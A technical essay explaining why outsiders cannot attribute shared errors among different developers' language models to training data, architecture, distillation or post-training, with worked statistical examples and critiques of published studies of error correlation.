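# Why controlled comparisons across AI developers cannot be run

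## What a controlled comparison of two developers' models would require

A fairly small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, build the large language models that most people use. These competing models often make the same mistakes. Researchers use the term "error correlation" when two models fail on the same questions, or give the same wrong answer, more often than independent models would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Blind guessing would produce a match a third of the time.

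Suppose two companies' models give the same wrong date for a treaty. The developers may have trained on the same faulty web page, or one may have trained its model on the other's answers. The two networks may have the same design and so the same weaknesses, or both companies may have rewarded the same confident style of answer late in training. Attribution means determining how much of the agreement each factor causes. The usual method is a controlled comparison, in which two models differ only in one chosen factor. Commercial developers don't supply such pairs, and outsiders can't make them.

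The source of models' shared mistakes matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each provider as a judge and used its answers as the answer key. A judge passes a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, in some cases especially those from the judge's own company. A common precaution is to pick a judge from a different company. That should help if the shared mistakes come from something each company does its own way, such as its late-stage training, but much less if they come from web pages that every company trains on.

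### What goes into a model

Developers start with pretraining, which is by far the largest stage. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and its parameters (internal numbers) are adjusted to make the right token likelier. The product is a base model. For attribution, the important facts are which documents were in the corpus and in what proportions. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), Liu, Bertsch and colleagues catalogued 92 models with published parameters and sorted their data into web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing, because model papers usually don't describe data in more detail.

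Architecture is the layout of the network. Most modern language models use the transformer design but differ in details such as how they encode word positions or normalise values between layers.

Scale covers the number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers use curves called scaling laws to predict fairly well how a model's prediction error falls as both grow. They typically hold architecture and data fixed when fitting these curves, so a scaling law already depends on a controlled comparison within one family of models.

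Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs reflect the teacher's own corpus, architecture and later training, so a student can inherit an error from a document it never saw. The problem arises even within single experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training a model to predict how its own answers would change under altered conditions, using training data from a much more capable model. The paper warns that any improvement may come entirely from distillation rather than from the training method under test.

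Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards some outputs over others, often based on human ratings. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of architectures, compares its models before this stage because a difference measured afterward could come from the post-training rather than the architecture. An outsider who can use a commercial model only as a finished assistant can't compare it this way.

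### The model nobody trained

Statisticians write causal questions in the notation of potential outcomes. Each unit has one outcome for every treatment it might have received, and an effect is the difference between two of those outcomes. Let $Y$ be some measured behaviour of a finished model, say the percentage of a fixed set of questions that it gets wrong. It depends on the developer's choices:

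$$Y(d, a, s, t, p, r)$$

Here $d$ is the corpus, $a$ the architecture, $s$ the scale, $t$ the teacher if there is one, $p$ the post-training, and $r$ the seed, which is the number that fixes the random starting parameters and the order of the data. The effect of training on corpus $d$ instead of $d'$ is then

$$Y(d, a, s, t, p, r) - Y(d', a, s, t, p, r)$$

with only the first argument changed. If the developer used $d$, anyone with access to the model can measure the left-hand term. The right-hand term belongs to a counterfactual model, the one the developer would have produced with the other corpus, and in most cases nobody ever trained it.

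Medicine has the same gap. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a heart patient who either gets a transplant or doesn't, so one of his two outcomes is never observed. Medical researchers deal with this by comparing averages over many patients. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to language models in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They wanted to know how much better a model predicts a passage because it trained on that passage. They measured how the model's predictions changed on passages it had trained on, then subtracted the change over the same interval on passages held out of training. This works because one training run contains an enormous number of passages, and because the open Pythia models they used came with their data and intermediate checkpoints. The effect of the whole corpus on the model can't be estimated this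 way, because the model is then a single unit, with nothing to average over.

Even in theory, the counterfactual model must be defined carefully. If a researcher removes a dataset and trains on the rest, the new model also trains for fewer steps, so a large dataset will look influential merely because of its size. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) therefore defines influence by comparison with a model trained without the dataset but for the same number of steps.

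The same form of question works for architecture. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) asks whether changing one component, with the training data held fixed, changes the errors blamed on that component and leaves the other errors unchanged. Checking the other errors makes the test demanding. Every output passes through every component, so it is always true that an error "passes through" any one of them.

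A controlled comparison would also have to account for the random seed. A researcher can ask how a corpus affected one particular model, or how it affects models built by the same recipe on average, across many seeds. Lesci and colleagues distinguish these questions, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that work on tracing behaviour to training data commonly confuses them. The first question matters to someone checking a deployed product, and the second to someone who wants to know whether common web text leads models to make similar errors.

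### Agreement belongs to a pair

So far $Y$ has described one model, but agreement can only be measured between two or more. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures joint failure by dividing the rate at which all the models fail on the same case by the rate expected if they failed independently. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong, independence predicts that both fail on 4%. If both actually fail on 12%, the ratio is 3. For a single model the ratio is always 1, so it carries no information.

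The treatment has to belong to the pair as well. Write $W(d_1, d_2)$ for the rate at which two developers' models give the same wrong answer when the first trains on corpus $d_1$ and the second on $d_2$, with all their other choices left alone. It is tempting to define the effect of sharing a corpus as $W(d,d) - W(d,d')$. But $d'$ might just be a worse corpus, one that causes more errors of every kind. A fairer definition uses each corpus equally often on both sides:

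$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W(d,d) + W(d',d')\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W(d,d') + W(d',d)\big)$$

A corpus that simply adds errors then cancels out, and what remains is the effect of having the same one.

"The same training corpus" needs a definition. It could mean identical files, 30% of documents in common, or the same false claim repeated on different sites with no documents in common. *Causal Inference* treats this as the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. The effect of "a heart transplant," for example, is not well defined if the result depends on which surgeon operates. A claim about shared data is similarly vague without a stated measure of corpus overlap.

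If the second developer's model is distilled from the first developer's, changing $d_1$ also changes the second model, unless the student keeps its old teacher. Epidemiologists call this interference, where one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. Here, $W(d',d)$ is undefined until the researcher specifies which teacher the student gets.

### Four conditions

Researchers can sometimes estimate an effect from existing models, without training counterfactual ones. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, set out the general assumptions for doing this in epidemiology. Applying them to language models and adding random variation gives four assumptions.

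The researcher must know the treatment, meaning which corpus, teacher or post-training each model had. There must also be no unmeasured confounder. A confounder is a factor that varies with the one under study and also affects the outcome. For example, if developers who buy more book text also pay for more human ratings, a researcher comparing their models will attribute the effects of the ratings to the books. A researcher who has measured the ratings can adjust for them.

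Adjustment requires common support, though, meaning that each value of the factor must occur together with each value of the other factors. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* points out that without common support, observations don't yield valid causal conclusions even when there is no confounding. It distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance from combinations that can't exist. A model trained on Alibaba's corpus with Google's post-training doesn't fit either description well. Such a model could exist, but it won't appear in a larger sample of commercial models, because the corpus and the post-training belong to different companies.

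The last condition is repeated runs with different seeds. *Physics of Language Models* describes a careful experiment that trained 64 models from scratch and, at each size, kept the tokens, data order, seed, tokenizer, depth and width the same. The experimenters tuned the learning rate for each model, over largely overlapping ranges, because a setting that suits one architecture can handicap another. Using one seed throughout makes the models more alike but doesn't show how much the results would change under a different seed, and Biderman and colleagues note that even high-level findings can be sensitive to the seed.

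The obstacles to comparing commercial models each break at least one of these conditions.

| Obstacle | Condition it breaks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about corpora, teachers and post-training | Known treatment; no unmeasured confounder | Outsiders can neither say what a model received nor adjust for the rest |
| Joint variation: each developer chooses its ingredients as a set | Common support | No two developers' models differ in one factor only |
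| Bundled changes between versions | No unmeasured confounder | Everything else in the same release moves with the factor |
| Contract terms against training on a model's outputs | Common support | Outsiders may not build the student models that would fill the gaps |
| Missing runs | Repeated runs | Chance and cause look alike |

Some published arguments fail to meet these requirements. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four developers' models erred in the same directions across 12,000 answers about systems of writing. The paper holds that the four share no training data "in any direct sense" and that a quirk of one architecture or training regime would have produced differing patterns. Outsiders can't check the first claim because they can't compare the training corpora. The second is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out causes that all four models have in common. *The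 Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated forecasting errors in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It lists overlapping training data first among its possible explanations, followed by similar human-feedback training and similar architecture, and doesn't separate them. The two papers therefore reason from conflicting premises about whether similar commercial models share training data.

### Two developers and two factors

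In a hypothetical case, two developers, Alder and Birch, have models with the same architecture and scale, and neither was trained on a teacher model's outputs. The models differ in corpus and post-training, and random seeds make no difference. On a set of questions that each have a popular wrong answer, Alder's model gives that answer 30% of the time and Birch's gives it 18% of the time.

| | Alder's post-training | Birch's post-training |
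|---|---|---|
| Alder's corpus | 30% | no such model |
| Birch's corpus | no such model | 18% |

Write $Y(\text{corpus}, \text{post-training})$ and use initials. The gap of 12 points splits like this:

$$Y(A,A) - Y(B,B) = \big(Y(A,A) - Y(B,A)\big) + \big(Y(B,A) - Y(B,B)\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the corpus and the second is the effect of post-training. Both contain $Y(B,A)$, which nobody has measured. If it were 30%, post-training would explain the whole gap, and if it were 18%, the corpus would. If it were 40%, Alder's corpus would reduce the error by 10 points and its post-training would add 22. Asking the two existing models more questions gives a more precise estimate of the 12-point gap, but doesn't show how much of it comes from the corpus and how much from post-training.

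Even a third model might not be enough to separate the effects of the corpus and post-training. If the lower-left model scores 28%, the corpus accounts for 2 points and post-training for 10. But if the upper-right model then scores 29%, changing the corpus makes an 11-point difference with Birch's post-training (29 against 18), compared with 2 points with Alder's. The factors interact, so 2 points and 11 points are both correct answers to "how much is due to the data?" This is a realistic possibility. Bommasani and colleagues found in their experiments that the effect of building several systems on one base model depended heavily on how the model was adapted for each system.

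The outsider is worse off when measuring agreement. The same four models would form four pairs with one member from each column, two with a common corpus and two without, as the formula for $W$ requires. Only one of these pairs exists, Alder's actual model with Birch's actual model, so the outsider has a single agreement value and no difference to split between the factors. This example has only two factors, whereas five factors with two settings each would make 32 combinations, even without repeated runs.

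### Ranking models and explaining them

Buyers can still find out which model is better without knowing why. If Birch's model gives the popular wrong answer less often than Alder's under the same test, a buyer who cares about those questions should prefer Birch's. Choosing a judge is also a ranking problem, up to a point. One can test several candidates on questions with known answers and keep the one that repeats the fewest mistakes of the model being judged. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar approach, calibrating each pairing of model and judge against true answers.

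Attribution has practical value because people mostly want a judge for questions that have no answer key, and because developers replace their models. Measurement would be enough if only the measured questions and versions mattered. But a buyer may ask whether agreement will persist after the next release, and a regulator may ask whether it would fall if companies stopped sharing a data supplier. Both are asking about models that haven't been measured, so a ranking of existing models can't answer them.

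Predicting benchmark scores accurately is not a substitute for a controlled comparison. Liu and colleagues reduced prediction error by between 3% and 28% by including details of architecture and data as well as scale. They call their analysis observational because they did not systematically train the models themselves, and they say that causal claims would need experiments. To test whether the proportion of code in a corpus had the effect their statistics suggested, they trained new, small models with different data mixes.

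## Why statistics on existing models cannot separate the causes of shared errors

Thousands of language models exist, and public leaderboards record the answers that many of them gave to each question. A researcher who can't train the models needed for a controlled comparison can still use these records to check whether pairs with the same developer or design share more mistakes than other pairs. Kim and colleagues did this with three datasets.

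The first dataset contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. It comes from a leaderboard of open-weight models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models. The second contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that also includes proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude. For the third, 20 models scored how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers scored 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

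On the two leaderboards, the researchers measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, which excludes agreement from both models being right. The 60% average mentioned earlier, against one third by chance, is for HELM. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% by chance. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than expected by chance. For the résumés, the researchers defined an error as the model's score minus the human score and measured how strongly two models' errors correlate.

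### What goes with agreement

They then ran a regression, which fits each pair's agreement as a sum of contributions from the pair's characteristics.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Pairs | 60,726 | 2,485 | 190 |
| Intercept | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Same architecture | 0.076 | not included | not included |
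| Accuracy of model 1 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| Accuracy of model 2 | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| Product of the two accuracies | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.043 |
| R² | 0.340 | 0.613 | 0.415 |

Accuracy is measured in standard deviations from the average, so the HELM intercept is the predicted agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. Two HELM models that are each one standard deviation above average should agree on 74% of their joint errors, and two that are each one standard deviation below average should agree on 52%. Having the same developer adds about 2 percentage points. In the résumé data, where accuracy means correlation with the human scores, the company coefficient is about the same size, but with only 190 pairs it isn't distinguishable from zero.

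Accuracy matters less on Hugging Face, and mostly through the product term, which is positive when both models are above average in accuracy or both are below. The regression there partly reflects the tendency of models with similar ability to make similar mistakes. It also includes the models' sizes, and models that differ more in size agree less.

R² is the share of the variation between pairs that these characteristics account for, which is 61% on HELM. It does not measure the level of agreement common to all pairs. An average HELM pair from two different companies agrees 27 points more often than chance, and no variable in the regression accounts for this excess.

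The architecture row has an entry only for Hugging Face, because the other two datasets include proprietary models, whose developers don't consistently publish architectural details. So the only column that separates architecture from company contains no GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

### One coefficient for everything a company does

Suppose agreement really does depend on four kinds of sharing:

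$$G = \alpha + \beta_d D + \beta_a A + \beta_t T + \beta_p P + \text{noise}$$

$G$ is a pair's agreement on joint errors. $D$, $A$, $T$ and $P$ measure, from 0 to 1, how much the two models share a corpus, an architecture and its code, a teacher, and post-training, respectively. For proprietary models, the analyst doesn't have these four numbers and has only a label $S$, which is 1 when both models come from the same company. If same-company pairs shared everything and other pairs shared nothing, the coefficient on $S$ would be the sum $\beta_d + \beta_a + \beta_t + \beta_p$.

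On HELM that sum is 0.022. All of it might come from the corpus, or the corpus might add 0.060 while post-training subtracts 0.038, which could happen if companies tune their models for different jobs. Both explanations predict the same agreement for every pair in the dataset, so adding more questions or pairs of this kind would not favour one over the other.

Actual companies share some things with each other and don't share everything internally. The coefficient then becomes

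$$\beta_S = \sum_k \beta_k \,(\bar{k}_{\text{within}} - \bar{k}_{\text{between}})$$

where each bracket is the average sharing of factor $k$ inside companies minus the average sharing between them. This makes the company coefficient a poor guide to how much a factor matters. Imagine that a shared corpus is very important, with $\beta_d = 0.25$, but that all developers train on much the same web text, so that corpus overlap is 0.9 within companies and 0.8 between them. The corpus then adds only 0.025 to the company coefficient. It adds another 0.20 to the intercept, where nobody will recognise it.

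The HELM numbers show a small company effect and a high intercept, which could be due to common web text. But the intercept includes the effect of anything all the models have in common, so it would look the same if the common factor were the transformer design, similar habits in post-training, or questions with one very tempting wrong option.

The Hugging Face company coefficient is three times as large, even though that regression accounts separately for architecture. The comparison may not mean much, but the coefficient is larger because a "company" on Hugging Face can be one person who uploaded several variants of somebody else's model.

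Models labelled as coming from different companies can also be related. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions (22%), and Kim and colleagues found that they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, or all but about four. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and the Llama 3.1 text model it builds on agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models. A common base model could explain the agreement, but so could a mix-up in the leaderboard's records. The regression treats the two as models from different companies with nothing in common.

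### What other people's fine-tunes add

Anyone can upload a modified version of an open-weight model to Hugging Face, and these uploads provide some combinations of base model and recipe that commercial developers don't. The list of 349 models includes several families of uploads that each appear, from their names, to apply one recipe to different base models. Two of these families overlap. The percentages are accuracies on the leaderboard's questions.

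| | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg-Doppel | 49% | 47% |
| Rombos 2.6 | 50% | 53% |

This is the Alder and Birch table with all four cells filled. Switching from the Qwen base to the Llama base lowers the score by 2 points with one recipe and raises it by 3 with the other, so base and recipe may well interact. The four models also form the pairs needed to study agreement, since two pairs share a base, two share a recipe, and two share neither. Comparing the pairs that share a base with those that share neither estimates how sharing a base affects agreement.

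The example is also rather messy because the two bases differ fivefold in size and the lower-right model builds on Nemotron, a version of Llama that Nvidia had already post-trained. The same list includes a cleaner case, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, which was released at three successive stages of post-training on one Llama base. Comparing those three versions holds the base's corpus, architecture and scale fixed.

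So there is common support here for separating the effect of the base model from that of later training, but not for separating the effects of the base model's ingredients. Everyone who fine-tunes Qwen 2.5 inherits Alibaba's corpus and architecture, and no uploaded model can change one and keep the other.

The architecture coefficient of 0.076 doesn't separate the causes either. The list gives architecture as the name of the code that loads the model. Falcon3 and a DeepSeek model have the same label as Meta's Llama, though different developers trained them. Two fine-tunes named after Microsoft's Phi-3 have Mistral's label, while Phi-3 has its own. Many pairs with matching labels also descend from the same base model, so the coefficient reflects both similar code and common ancestry, including a shared training corpus.

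Selecting models by accuracy causes a further problem. Kim and colleagues began with the 500 most accurate models and kept at most the five best from each uploader. A model built on a weak base gets onto such a list only if its recipe is unusually good. Weak bases and good recipes will therefore tend to go together among the selected models, even if uploaders originally combined them at random.

### Accuracy is also a result

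The regression compares pairs of models at equal accuracy, but accuracy depends partly on the corpus, scale and post-training, which are the factors whose effects a researcher wants to know.

Suppose two developers buy the same collection of textbooks, and each model's accuracy rises by one standard deviation as a result. Going by the HELM coefficients, the models' agreement rises by about 13 points. All of that increase appears in the accuracy rows, so a researcher who adjusts for accuracy before asking whether shared data matters removes the main way it mattered in this example.

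The adjusted figure measures something narrower: whether two equally accurate models agree more if they share data. Somebody choosing between two equally good judges might want that, but a regulator who wants to know what would happen if the developers stopped buying the same textbooks needs the total effect. Even the narrower effect is hard to estimate this way, because if two models are equally accurate, the one with the worse corpus probably had another advantage, such as more scale or better post-training. Holding accuracy fixed therefore makes these factors vary together, for the same reason that selecting accurate uploads does.

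Accuracy also affects which questions enter the agreement rate, the share of questions both models miss on which they give the same answer. Better models miss fewer questions, and the ones they still miss may be of a different kind. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer key. Two competent models both give the true answer to those 30 and are marked wrong. If they also both miss 200 other questions and agree on half of these, their agreement rate is 130 out of 230, or 57%. If two better models both miss only 50 others, and again agree on half, the rate is 55 out of 80, or 69%. The rate is 12 points higher even though the better models agree no more often on the questions with correct keys. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that some wrong answers are closer to correct and more accurate models may choose them more often.

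Other measures handle accuracy differently. Goel, Struber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. Like other chance-adjusted measures, it compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from the two accuracies:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

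Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would give the same answer about 65% of the time by chance, if wrong answers were spread evenly. If they actually give the same answer 75% of the time, their chance-adjusted agreement is about 0.28. An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for accuracy but treats any two wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Two models that both slightly prefer the same wrong option are therefore rated less similar than two that are both sure of it.

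Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were on average more similar to other developers' models of the same capability class. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler measure, so it is less likely to come from one choice of formula. But among existing models, the more capable ones tend to be larger, newer and trained on more text, and a better measure of similarity can't show which of these is responsible. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also needs the models' output probabilities, which an outsider may not have.

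### 2,485 pairs from 71 models

The standard errors in the regression tables are very small. The architecture coefficient, for example, is 102 times its standard error. The errors are this small because the regressions treat the 60,726 pairs of models as independent observations, even though all the pairs are drawn from the same 349 models.

Each HELM model belongs to 70 pairs, so if one model answers in an odd way, 70 observations shift together. Kim and colleagues mention no correction for this, such as standard errors that allow for correlation between pairs that share a model. Each model also comes from a single training run, so some of what looks like a developer's style could be variation between random seeds.

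The company coefficient has the weakest support. The 71 models come from 15 companies, and only 228 of the 2,485 pairs are of models from the same company. Google's 12 models and Meta's 10 account for 111 of those, while Snowflake, DeepSeek and Databricks have one model each and therefore no pairs.

Suppose the similarity between models from the same company varies across companies, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Google and Meta contribute so many of the 228 pairs that averaging over all the pairs is only about as precise as averaging over six equally represented companies. The standard error from this variation alone would be about 2 points. The published standard error is half a point and the coefficient is 2.2, so the HELM data may not even be enough to show that the next company's models would resemble each other. Resampling whole companies instead of pairs would give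 a more realistic margin of error.

None of this biases the estimates in one direction. The accuracy coefficients on HELM are large enough that they would probably remain significant after a correction. But additional pairs from the same few developers add much less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

### Independent compared with what?

All these results compare models' agreement with an assumed rate for unrelated models. Kim and colleagues calculate their chance level by assuming that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option. But exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If three quarters of wrong answers on each HELM question landed on one option and the rest split evenly, two models that erred independently would agree 59% of the time, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found.

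The same thing happens with joint failure. Say two models each get 80% of questions right. Both always get half the questions right, and each independently fails 40% of the other half. Both then fail on 8% of all questions, twice the 4% expected from their overall accuracies alone.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and Kim and colleagues'.) They reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together:

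$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ handles item $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, and $d_i$ reflects how easy the item is. $a_i$ sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. The analysis treated every answer option as an item, which turned HELM's questions into 56,168 items and made it possible to estimate which wrong options were tempting. It then checked whether models still agreed more than these estimates predicted.

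When difficulty was held constant across items, correlations between models were slightly higher than under the earlier measures. When difficulty could vary, the correlations were much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so errors it attributes to difficulty may still come from shared training data. If every developer trained on a web page with the wrong date for a treaty, the method would rate the question about that treaty as difficult and the wrong date as a tempting option. It would then attribute the shared error to difficulty, even though the shared page caused it. Adjusting for difficulty can therefore remove the effect that a study of common training data is meant to measure.

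A second experiment supports this. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations among them fell to the level of noise, even though one would expect these models to be alike. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other developers' models. They repeated the analysis on 57 small models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, including 40 random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone but alike once other types of model were added, because only then could the analysis distinguish questions that were hard for forests from questions that were hard for all the models.

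Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, there is some set of hidden item properties under which the models are independent. An analyst can therefore always explain the models' agreement by allowing enough hidden properties, but will find unexplained agreement everywhere if they allow too few. The analyst has to decide beforehand which sources of agreement to set aside, because that choice can't be determined from the answers alone.

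On Hugging Face, with two dimensions of ability, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to follow model families, contributors and development pipelines, and didn't match strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some real dependence exists among these models. On HELM, ability reduced to one dimension that tracked accuracy, and they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or just too similar for the method to work.

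### Two arguments from agreement to a cause

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, by Theodor Spiro, reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The average correlation between the models barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes they had probably seen in training.

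The baseline is again the difficulty. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors on a question therefore contain the same outcome. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two forecasts that have nothing to do with each other or with the outcome $o$, then

$$\text{Cov}(p_1 - o,\; p_2 - o) = \text{Var}(o)$$

If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would have errors that correlate at 0.75. This shows that zero is the wrong point of comparison, and that the human range would need to be calculated from the same questions with the same formula. It doesn't show that the three models' errors are unrelated, because the models forecast far better than random. A simple fix would be to correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that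 didn't.

Spiro doesn't separate his three candidate causes, but he suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. His evidence is that, across five topics, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release. This inference holds only if the resemblance came through text. But the human and model errors for a topic are both calculated by subtracting the same outcomes from the forecasts, so if few of the expected events happened, both groups would look overconfident. Five topics are also very few for a correlation.

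*The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, by Hiroki Fukui, attributes shared errors to the web text that all developers use. Four models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. For each question, Fukui calculated how far each model's error rates departed from what the feature's frequency in the answer key would predict. These departures correlated at 0.85 or more for every pair of models.

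Fukui rules out the quirks of single companies, but this points to the web only if the web is the only relevant thing the four models share. All four are also language models that had some form of assistant training and answered the same forced yes-or-no prompts. Of their 172 common errors, 137 were a "yes" where the answer key had "no." A general tendency to answer "yes" could contribute to that without any misleading text about scripts. The argument also assumes that none of the four models learned from another's outputs.

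Measuring shared errors also requires a correct answer key. Fukui built the key with some help from a language model, and he acknowledges that experts could dispute parts of it, particularly whether a script is "used for religion," which accounts for 75 of the 172 items. He repeated the analysis without that question and the correlations stayed high. Other entries also look doubtful. The key says that Arabic and Japanese hiragana don't use diacritics, although both add marks to letters to change how they sound. When all four models answer "yes" for these scripts, they may agree because they are right.

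The high correlations may also come from how Fukui calculates them. For each question, he subtracts the same expected rate from all four models' error rates, which tends to make the differences correlate, just as subtracting a common outcome from forecasts does. He reports that the raw error rates agree less closely and takes the closer agreement after subtraction as a sign of common bias, but the subtraction alone would also tend to produce it.

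The evidence would look much the same whether or not shared web text was the right explanation in both cases. It may still be right, and it is probably the first explanation most people in the field would think of.

### What the best adjustments recover

Researchers do have better tools than a company label. An observational scaling law uses models from many developers to estimate how performance rises with scale, usually with a separate level for each family:

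$$\text{score} = \alpha_f + \beta \log(\text{training compute})$$

This removes model size as an important confounder. The remaining term, $\alpha_f$, is the level of family $f$. It combines the effects of the family's corpus, architecture and post-training, so it has the same problem as the company coefficient. Liu and colleagues got further with their 92 open models because they could add details of architecture and data to the equation, but they still used new training runs to test a causal claim. For proprietary models, analysts often lack the compute figure as well.

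Another correction adjusts for unequal practice for the test. Some developers include exam-style questions in training, which can raise scores and may also make models choose the same options. An analyst can give every model the same extra training on material like the test and then measure again. If a difference between two models disappears, unequal practice probably explains it. Practice is a less likely cause if the difference remains, but the corpus, architecture and post-training are still possible causes. The method requires permission and access to train each model further, which open weights make much easier.

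With present data, the most informative study would probably combine these steps on open-weight models. It would compare pairs of models that share a base with pairs that share a fine-tuning recipe, match them on size, give them all the same practice, and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole families. It would report results with and without an adjustment for question difficulty. It could estimate how much a shared base and shared later training each add to agreement among the kinds of models people upload to Hugging Face. The analyst would need to know what each developer trained on to divide the effect of the base any further.

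## Training data that developers do not disclose

To work out how much a shared corpus contributes to shared errors, a researcher first needs to know how much training text two models have in common. A count of shared documents isn't enough, because a model learns more from text it sees many times. A better measure of corpus overlap compares how much of its training each developer spent on each text:

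$$O(A,B) = \sum_i \min(w_i^A,\; w_i^B)$$

Here $w_i^A$ is the fraction of tokens in developer A's training that came from text $i$, counting repeats. The sum is 1 if both developers trained on the same texts in the same proportions, and 0 if they had no text in common. Developers train in stages, so each stage should have its own figure. Nobody outside the companies knows these fractions for proprietary models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

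In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how repeating a document in training affects the probability a model assigns to its text. They reran the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents and randomly chose one from each pair to replace some of the original training text. The institute had already released a model trained from the same seed without these documents, which allowed a direct comparison that is rarely possible. One exposure to a scientific paper made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. Eight exposures made them about 17% more likely, and 32 roughly doubled their probability.

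The timing of exposure also matters. Documents inserted early in the stage initially had about four times the effect of those inserted near the end, because the training recipe makes smaller and smaller updates. Later training then erased at least 79% of the early documents' effect, so the two groups ended up with almost the same effect. Banaei and colleagues warn that this result depends on the schedule of update sizes. Under another developer's schedule, the same document could have a much larger or smaller effect depending on when the model saw it.

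Corpora also differ widely in how often they repeat the same text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compares how often 747 sentences from novels occur in the OLMo corpus and in the Pile, an older open corpus. The rank correlation between the two counts is 0.15. A typical sentence from *Moby-Dick* appeared about 100 times in the OLMo corpus and 10 times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in the OLMo corpus and 14 times in the Pile. A list of the documents that two corpora share would not show these differences in repetition.

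### Named sources and shared text

Developers who describe their training data tend to name its sources. The most common is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but knowing that two developers used it reveals very little about how much their data overlaps. The table adds a third hypothetical developer, Cedar, to the earlier example of Alder and Birch. Each row is a fixed set of pages, and each number is the share of a developer's training tokens that comes from that set, spread evenly over its pages.

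| Set of pages | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Forum answers | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Online textbooks | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Blogs and product reviews | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| Source named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | News archive, encyclopaedia, forum |

Alder and Birch name the same source, but their training data overlaps by 15% (5 + 5 + 5). Alder and Cedar name entirely different sources, but their data overlaps by 75% (30 + 20 + 25) because the crawler had picked up public copies of the pages that Cedar got directly.

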